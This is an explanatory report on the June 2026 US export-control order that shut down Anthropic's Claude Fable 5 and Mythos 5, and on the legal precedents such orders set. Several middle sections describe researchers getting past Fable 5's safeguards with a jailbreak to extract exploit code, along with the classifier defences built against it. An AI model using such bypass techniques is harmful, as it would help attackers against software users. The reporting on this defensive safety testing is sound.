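# Government safety orders to AI developers and the precedents they set

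## Orders, requests and rules, and what "precedent" means for each

Governments have begun to intervene in the release of individual AI models, sometimes ordering the developer to restrict a model, change it or take it offline. If the developer complies, the dispute over that model usually ends. It is still unclear what that compliance changes for later models and other developers.

The main case began on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to keep foreign nationals from using its two most capable systems, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

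Commentators soon used the word "precedent" in different senses. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, used it to mean individual enforcement decisions that accumulate until they work like a rule. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warned that the episode could set the default rules for later administrations. To a lawyer, the word usually means a court ruling, and a government order may not lead to one if the company obeys it.

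### Four instruments

An order is a demand from a public authority to a named company, with legal penalties for disobedience. The authority can lawfully demand only what a statute allows, but an order can take effect within hours. In June, Commerce used an "is informed" letter, with which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tells a company that it now needs a licence for a stated export. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter binds at once, without the public notice and comment of ordinary rulemaking. An order can also have effects well beyond what it requires. Commerce demanded a licence only for access by foreign persons, but American customers also lost the models because Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality.

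A request has no stated penalty, and the company may lawfully refuse, though refusing may still have consequences. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models because the Trump administration asked it to, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Rozenshtein relates an account by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the administration first asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw Fable 5 and turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused. This is the government's side of the story, but any developer who has read it has reason to expect that refusing a request could lead to an order. The June episode may therefore have given requests more weight without any change in the law.

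A voluntary accord is a joint public promise by several companies. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology executives signed with President Trump later in 2026. It is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* pointed out. Any force it has comes from publicity and from the chance that lawmakers will later write its terms into law. The signatories conceded that possibility in passages quoted by Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

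A general rule or statute binds every company that fits its description until someone repeals it or a court strikes it down. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems with a stop button or something similar. Binding duties to stop a system are rare. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and finds such duties in only seven, and none of the forty fully specifies when operation may resume. The scarcity of such rules is a large part of why an order to one company attracts so much attention. Without a rule on when a model must go offline, officials and companies have little to reason from except the most recent case.

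An executive order instructs the president's own agencies rather than setting a general rule. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. A commentary in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a licence by executive order anyway,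 without an existing statute to rely on or a new one from Congress.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only" and reports that the administration completed it in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The law clearly distinguishes a request from an order, but the difference is much less clear to a company with a launch scheduled.

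### Six ways an order can outlast itself

Once a government withdraws an order, the company no longer has to obey it. Any lasting effect must come about in some other way, and the kind of evidence it leaves depends on how it came about.

| Route | What would show that it happened | What would show that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | A court decides whether the agency had the power it claimed, and later courts cite the decision | The lawsuit ends without an answer to that question |
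| Agency practice | The agency sends the same kind of order again, or gives the earlier one as a reason | Later cases fit the reasoning of the earlier order and the agency leaves them alone |
| Fix or promise demanded again | Officials ask for the same safeguard or commitment for another model | Later models go out without it and officials do not object |
| Expectation at the next release | A developer delays or narrows a release unasked and names the earlier order as the reason | Developers release models just as they did before the order |
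| General rule | A regulator or legislature adopts a binding text with the same trigger or the same remedy | No binding text appears, or it governs something else |
| Copying by another regulator | A different authority makes a similar demand and refers to the first | Other authorities do nothing, or respond in some other way |

Only a court ruling creates precedent in the legal sense. In the United States, a federal appeals court's decision binds the trial courts in its region, while a trial court's decision binds no other court, although other judges may find it persuasive. A company that obeys an order without suing creates no precedent, because no judge has anything to decide. Other people can sue, but once the government lifts the order, a court may dismiss their suit as moot, meaning that the dispute has ended. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI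 Models*, published on Mondaq, mentions an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada who asked a court to strike down the June order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Agency practice can set a precedent without a court ruling. Hoefer worried that officials would decide what counts as a dangerous model one enforcement action at a time, creating a framework before anyone had deliberately defined it. That June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter was already describing a "shadow AI policy" made up of interventions in the affairs of particular companies. But practice can also weigh against an agency. In three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The Mayer Brown lawyers report that industry has relied on these opinions ever since and that they were still on the BIS website after the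 June order. Anyone who wants to treat one letter to Anthropic as settled practice has to explain why it outweighs those opinions.

A precedent can also come from the fixes and promises a company makes to get its model back. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier, a separate model that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones, to stop the technique that had alarmed officials. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models. By its terms, that promise applies to Anthropic's next release. It matters for OpenAI or Google only if officials use it as a template and ask them to accept the same condition.

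Expectation is the hardest of these to observe, because a developer can adjust to what happened to a competitor without any official doing anything. The risk is counting old habits as new ones. Pre-release testing by the government began before the June order. Perez dates the first agreements on it to August 2024, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of work with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A later developer that shows its model to government testers would therefore be continuing an existing practice. Government approval of the first customers would be a real change, and OpenAI seems to have feared that it would become permanent, since it said in June that such a process should not become the "long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire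 to Licensing*, 2026).

In export control of chips, private "is informed" letters have often come before broader public restrictions, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained. A later rule shows that such a letter set a precedent only if it resembles the letter in substance. BIS published an interim rule in November 2026, five months after its letter to Anthropic, but the two differ in substance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) shows that the rule regulates advanced computing chips in data centres that serve companies with headquarters in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also removes the control category for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Bills are not evidence of a precedent either until a legislature passes them. A member of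 Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and in November a business leaders' group was still asking for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Where AI companies are based limits which other governments could copy the order. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, nearly everyone else. A dependent state can bar a model from its own market, but it has no frontier developer at home whose exports it could stop. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access, keep openly downloadable models in reserve and pool capacity with their neighbours. If governments follow that advice because of the June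 2026 order, it will have had a large effect on them without being copied.

### When a later demand counts as an effect

When one demand follows another, that does not necessarily mean the first caused the second. The order to Anthropic may not have been the precedent for OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6, though the launch came two weeks later and involved the same administration and the same fear of hacking. Trump had signed his executive order on frontier models before either event, and OpenAI itself tied its restricted launch to work on the framework under that order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, counts both the Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 restrictions as proof that the supposedly voluntary programme was really compulsory pre-approval, as the writer had argued at the signing. On that view, neither restriction caused the other. The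 models themselves are another common cause, since an official alarmed by one company's hacking-capable model may well feel the same about a rival's, even without an earlier case to point to.

An earlier order may have set a precedent for a later demand if the authority uses the same legal tool, repeats the same conditions, or cites the earlier case. Concluding that it did requires ruling out other causes that explain the demand equally well.

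The more unusual a shared feature is, the stronger the evidence that an earlier case served as a precedent. BIS had used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it wrote to Anthropic, so another letter about chips would not be evidence that the June 2026 letter had set a precedent. A letter to a second developer about access to a running model would be much stronger evidence, because Rozenshtein identifies the Anthropic letter as the first use of export controls for that purpose. Among conditions, a promise to report malicious use is ordinary enough that two companies could arrive at it separately. Repeating the licence requirement for every foreign person in the world, whatever their country or purpose, would be stronger evidence, because the Mayer Brown lawyers read that requirement as unprecedented on the legal grounds Commerce gave. An explicit citation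 is the most direct evidence, although officials sometimes cite an earlier case for a decision they would have taken anyway.

An order's effect as a precedent also depends on how later officials interpret it. Hoefer describes two readings. Under the first, the government should act only when a model adds something to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough, however many rival models share it. The second reading would expose far more models to control, since nearly every frontier model has some capability that an official could call sensitive. Anthropic interpreted the order in this broader way. It said the government had shown it only a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give output that its safeguards should block, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would in effect halt all new frontier releases.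 This warning can be checked against later events, because if officials adopted that standard, a minor jailbreak of any later frontier model should lead to another order.

The order may also make the government slower to issue another. Rozenshtein observed that a long ban on a leading American model could shake confidence in the whole US industry, and that risk could make an administration hesitate. Or the order may have had more to do with Anthropic than with AI. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and that dispute was still in court. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If hostility to Anthropic explains the order, the absence of orders to its competitors would be weak evidence that officials had become more cautious.

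The absence of a known second order or repeated condition is also weak evidence, because either could exist without the public knowing. Commerce does not publish "is informed" letters, Anthropic negotiated its promises in private, and the August framework was still unpublished months later. And if the June order frightened other developers into agreeing to requests, the government would not have needed a second order.

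## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

### Launch and warning

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers and other defences meant to keep users from accessing the model's hacking skills. Only those defences separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public, so a report of a way around them was bound to cause alarm.

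Officials already had misgivings about who was using Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on the Washington Post, reports that the administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to the earlier Mythos model that Anthropic introduced in April. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Post also reported that officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. By the Post's account, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls, the remedy Commerce later used, even before Fable 5 went on sale.

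The launch also came a week after President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models. Several people told Fox Business, for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials later complained that the company had not waited for the clearinghouse that was supposed to review such releases. But participation was voluntary and the clearinghouse did not yet exist, so Anthropic broke no rule by launching when it did, though it may have disappointed officials who thought they had an understanding.

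Within two days of the launch, Amazon's researchers reported that they could get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors with at least $13 billion in the company, promptly notified Anthropic. According to two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday, 11 June, during a call about something else. They suggested that he tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's. Amazon has not publicly confirmed the calls. Its spokesperson said that governments often consult large cloud providers about security risks and that the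 company keeps those discussions private.

### The demand to fix or withdraw

Accounts of the next 24 hours diverge, and most of them come from people who would not give their names.

Officials describe a long effort to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico, reports that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, tried for about a day. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats a Politico quotation in which one official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". The senior official who spoke to Fox Business accused the company of recklessness and claimed that Anthropic had at first said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach.

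People close to Anthropic deny nearly all of this. They told Fox Business that there was no retreat, that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that nobody refused to fix anything. They said the first call contained no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Herrera and Nolan likewise date the administration's first contact to Friday, 12 June, and describe a demand that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

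On the call, Amodei defended the safeguards and said that a specific bypass of this kind posed less risk than a broad one, according to the Politico account quoted in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Bessent reportedly told him he was making a "bad decision" by not withdrawing the model.

Much of the disagreement is about what Anthropic refused to do. The company declined to withdraw a product on evidence it found weak, and officials described this as a refusal to fix a flaw. Anthropic could hardly have delivered a fix within 90 minutes, because blocking the technique meant training a new classifier. If its account of the deadline is right, the choice between fixing and withdrawing was in practice a demand to withdraw. If officials did spend a full day on the matter, Anthropic had more time to offer something short of withdrawal, such as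 a temporary restriction while its engineers worked. Which account is right affects how much warning other developers can expect before a request becomes an order.

### The letter and the shutdown

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. He required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited export-control provisions on emerging technology and foreign military intelligence but did not explain why these models needed controls. He also warned of criminal and civil penalties. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* noted that the requirement would stay in force until BIS revised or rescinded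 it in a later letter.

Legally, the order was a licence requirement, not a ban. Anthropic could still offer both models to Americans in the United States, and it could ask BIS for permission to serve anyone else. But the requirement took effect immediately, and the company could not check nationality in real time.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. Under the export regulations, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil has in effect exported it to the country he comes from, so the order covered a French engineer in Boston too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations' definition of a foreign person also includes companies not incorporated in the United States. An American customer on holiday in Paris was arguably covered as well, because the letter required a licence for any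 destination abroad. To block only the users the order covered, Anthropic would have had to establish the citizenship or residence status of every user, including people who reached the models through a business customer's account, and cut off its own foreign employees.

The shutdown came that evening. Willison (2026), a software developer, was sending Fable 5 a test request about once a minute. He received an answer shortly before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the directive, but in the more detailed accounts that deadline came before the letter. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message directed users to one of them, Claude Opus 4.8.

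The government may have wanted the total shutdown. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi's critical commentary on the episode, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that officials used the export control to force Anthropic to take the model down completely. That would fit their unsuccessful request for withdrawal earlier that day, and it would explain why they chose a requirement so broad that no consumer service could meet it overnight.

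No public account says Anthropic applied for a licence. BIS does not publish applications, so one could have gone unnoticed, but the way the controls ended suggests that licensing played little part. Commerce lifted the requirement by letter, in two stages, after negotiations, and no report mentions it granting or refusing a licence. Applying would have made little sense for Fable 5, a product for hundreds of millions of users. Lutnick had demanded an "individually-validated license", which in export practice covers particular transactions with particular recipients. The procedure suited Mythos 5 better, since its users were a short list of known organisations.

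### The dispute over the bypass

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, but that it had reviewed a demonstration and a report it believed to be the basis for the order. In its view, these showed Fable 5 identifying a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic added that outside and internal teams had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

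On 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Its first statement had not mentioned this. When the company gave the same material to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the results, but the models are public and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests.

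The government's public case was shorter. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science advisory council, blamed Anthropic's refusal to fix the jailbreak and said the controls were meant to get it fixed, according to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). He called the problem serious but easy to resolve. An unnamed White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to Politico reporting relayed by We Got This Covered, an entertainment site. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee, "It wasn't based on a phone call," as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing body.

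Kessler's reference to CAISI does not fit easily with Anthropic's account of the agency's findings. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's description, and CAISI may have qualified it, but the account makes it harder to believe that weak safeguards alone led the government's own experts to recommend the order.

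News reports gave two other reasons for the order. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the first report of the letter, cited an official who said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Either motive would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the jailbreak of Fable 5 did not affect, and would have remained after Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique.

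The only outside expert known to have read Amazon's paper at the time sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a member of a technical advisory committee at Commerce, concluded in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model had done ordinary defensive work that any capable model can do. She thought that the behaviour could not justify an export control and that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at repairing software. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison reproduced, that the company was not paying her.

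More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter dated 14 June that asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The signatories, who included the well-known security executive Alex Stamos, argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order took tools from defenders while Chinese developers were only months behind. The letter is useful evidence about what other models could do, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself because, as Moussouris noted, her colleagues had not yet read the paper.

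The government has one possible reply to the experts' argument, which Zvi stated fairly even though he thought the order absurd. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats only a few flowers, the keeper still has to worry about the cage. Likewise, although Amazon's examples were trivial, a method that got past the safeguards once might also have reached the skills that made Mythos dangerous. To find out, Zvi proposed testing whether someone using the bypass on Fable 5 could do better than someone using GPT-5.5 on real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that weaker models missed. Anthropic's published comparison is narrower, because it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

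The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated. It is unclear whether the same technique could have unlocked more, and the government has released nothing that would settle the question. Amodei judged the bypass by what it added to tools that anyone could already use, while the officials seem to have treated any breach of the barrier between Fable and Mythos as enough to justify the order.

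### From impasse to release

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts at that point reported that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider unattainable for any current AI model. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked unsuccessfully for an exemption for British users. In a passage that Zvi quotes, an administration official told the New York Post that exempting any single country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical".

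The negotiations became less hostile when Amodei stepped back. According to Bloomberg's sources, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other senior officials, who told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns (republished in Fortune, 2026).

Mythos 5 came back first. On Friday, 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but stayed under control because it was a consumer product, and Commerce could not name and judge every recipient as it could for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter,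 in which Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

Four days later, Lutnick ended the requirement for both models. He wrote in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" to export either one, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Besides the promise to coordinate on future models, he recorded Anthropic's pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks", as Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. By then Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That fell well short of an unbreakable model, so either the government lowered its demands during the talks or the press had overstated them.

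Anthropic restored access for users worldwide on its own services on Wednesday, 1 July, and said the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as soon as possible. The order had lasted 18 days. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick announced the end of the order by saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He used the word "approve" even though the product had needed no federal approval when it launched three weeks earlier.

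The government stayed involved with Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on wider access for the remaining Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. At least part of this arrangement predated the order, since the administration had vetted lists of Mythos users before June.

### Congress asks for reasons

While the models were still offline, four members of the House, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, warned that the action could set a precedent for the whole industry. The members asked what evidence showed a risk of foreign military-intelligence use, who had carried out the technical evaluation, and whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked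 when officials first contacted Anthropic and whether those officials had given it a chance to fix the problem. Finally, they asked about the criteria for restoring access and whether Commerce had sent, or planned to send, similar letters to other developers. They requested a response by 26 June.

No written reply from Commerce is on the public record. The closest is Kessler's testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, which covered only part of the list. He said that BIS had not put the letter through the State, Defense and Energy review that licence applications receive, and that the law did not require it to. He identified CAISI as the government's assessor but did not describe its findings. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the alarm. In the exchanges that S&P Global reported, he also did not say whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models,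 the question on which Anthropic had based most of its defence.

Kessler said more about other developers. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward under a programme that was supposed to be voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. He did not announce a second letter, but by then other developers already had reason to think about the first.

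## The legal tool behind the order and how easily it can be used again

When Kessler told the House committee that BIS had tools to limit a model's spread, the only one it had publicly used on a developer was the "is informed" letter. How vulnerable other developers are to a similar letter depends on what export law lets Commerce control. Lawyers disagreed considerably about that, even though the June shutdown happened quickly.

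### How an "is informed" letter works

Most export controls apply to every exporter. BIS publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and companies can look up which destinations require a licence for their products. An "is informed" letter creates a requirement only for the company that receives it, and takes effect immediately without public comment. Just Security explained that the government does not publish these letters, so competitors may never hear of them. This one became public because Anthropic announced it the same evening and Bloomberg published the text four days later.

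BIS had used such letters in the chip trade. The law firm HSF Kramer describes them as an informal way to add licence requirements for particular products, and says BIS sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia as recently as 2025 about products for China. Such chip letters concern physical products and a destination that officials distrust, whereas Lutnick's letter to Anthropic concerned two models that customers used over the internet and singled out no customer or country.

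Lutnick signed the letter. According to HEAL Security, it covered exports of either model from the United States, access by foreign persons, and transfers between foreign countries or within one. Section 4819 of title 50 of the U.S. Code also makes it unlawful to cause, aid or abet a breach, so a cloud company that knowingly kept selling access to Fable 5 could have been liable too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to check their own software, since an internal tool that passes a foreign employee's request to the model might itself make an unlicensed export.

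To keep serving foreign users lawfully, Anthropic would have had to apply for licences through BIS's online portal, with little chance of getting them. Section 744.22 of the export regulations, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, requires BIS to review applications with a presumption of denial. It also requires applicants to disclose all they know about the military-intelligence use or user involved. Anthropic would have had nothing to disclose about an ordinary user, such as a schoolteacher in Leeds, but the presumption would formally still have applied.

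### Emerging technology and foreign military intelligence

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It requires Commerce to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce may do so through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes an "is informed" letter almost exactly. Congress did not limit the power to exports to hostile countries.

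However, the power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, the White House and several departments decide which technologies qualify, through a process that must include public notice and comment. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would slow the technology's spread. The security experts who defended Anthropic raised much the same questions when they argued that Chinese developers were only months behind.

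Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone put the Claude models through this process before 12 June. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had complied with the process and, if not, what entitled the department to bypass it. Kessler later testified that the order had undergone no interagency review and needed none, S&P Global reported. That testimony did not explain when or how anyone had identified the models as an emerging technology. Commerce could answer that Congress allowed interim controls so that officials could act before a slow process had finished. The word "interim" supports that reading, but the reference to technology already identified counts against it. The statute also requires the Secretary, when setting the level of control, to take into account which countries face restrictions and the technology's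 likely users and uses. A blanket worldwide requirement fits that instruction poorly, though "take into account" leaves a Secretary a good deal of room.

Section 744.22 has no such process, but it covers much less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching certain foreign military-intelligence services. The agencies it names belong to ten countries and include Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. It defines "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining military items on the US control lists in support of one of those services. An ordinary user in France or Canada falls outside the rule unless acting for one of those services.

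The government's best defence of the order's scope is that the rule covers the risk of an item being diverted to the military intelligence services of listed countries, as well as direct sales to them. A consumer service with hundreds of millions of accounts cannot easily distinguish a Russian officer using an address in Paris from a tourist, and only a worldwide requirement would close that gap. The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But almost any product sold online could be diverted in this way, and if that were enough to justify a worldwide requirement, the rule's list of countries would hardly matter. The risk of diversion also does not explain why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and the known organisations that used Mythos 5, since officials could have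 checked them one by one.

Section 4817 can therefore support a worldwide control, but arguably only after a public process. Section 744.22 requires no such process, but it covers a short list of spy agencies. Lutnick's order applied worldwide without a public process, and it is doubtful that citing both sections gave him a power that neither gives alone.

### Is a reply from a model an export?

Both provisions require an export. Suppose an engineer in Lyon types a question into Fable 5 and gets back a paragraph about a piece of software, while the model stays on a server in the United States. Hoefer pointed out that export authorities were developed for discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, and that a model anyone can call at any time fits them awkwardly. If Anthropic exported something to Lyon, it must have been the model's weights, the paragraph, or the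 ability to use the model.

Sending an item out of the country is an export, but the deemed-export rule, which covered the French engineer in Boston, applies only to the release of technology or source code. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* regulation, technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives it in an oral or written exchange. Both require the technology to reach the foreign person.

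Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export control best. The Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving a foreign person access to weights is probably a release. But the engineer in Lyon never receives the weights. A control on weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warned that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

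Lutnick's order covered more than weights. The Mayer Brown lawyers say treating a model itself as controlled technology would be a first for Commerce. The regulations' definition of technology mentions "models", but the lawyers note that the word has been there since at least 1996, well before AI models existed. A Biden administration rule had created a separate control category for weights in January 2025. Lutnick could not easily have relied on it, because the Trump administration had announced that it was dropping the rule and would not enforce it.

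The regulations treat information as technology if someone needs it to develop, produce or use an item they cover. Rozenshtein argues that this could include some of a model's replies, such as instructions for building software used in cyberattacks. On this view, the model's reply is clearly released, because the user receives it. A 2009 BIS opinion indirectly supports the idea that replies can be technology. In it, the agency said that a cloud provider sends customers technology under the regulations when it gives them non-public technical assistance, such as instructions or consulting, to help them use its service.

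Lutnick's order covered all of the models' replies, including recipes and school essays, but very few of them would qualify as controlled technology. The Harvard essay argues that Lutnick identified no controlled item that the replies would help anyone make, and that replies nobody has yet written amount at most to potential access. The regulations also exempt published information, so some dangerous-sounding replies would fall outside them. If the software flaws in Amazon's demonstration were already public, a reply describing them may not have been controlled technology.

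Rozenshtein suggests that the government could justify a ban on all foreign use as a precaution if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the few replies that export law covers. The legality of the order would then depend on how well the filters worked, which Anthropic and the government disputed in June.

Lutnick's letter makes most sense if merely letting a foreign person use the model is an export, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had for years rejected similar arguments about other online services. When a company asked whether renting out computing power over the internet was an export, BIS (2009) answered that it was not, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. BIS added that the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality was thus consistent with advice BIS had given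 the industry 17 years earlier.

In a 2011 opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that a cloud provider needed no deemed-export licences for the foreign nationals who administered its systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found that no software is exported when an online store's customers run a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. Even foreign government users could run certain restricted encryption programs on an American server without a licence.

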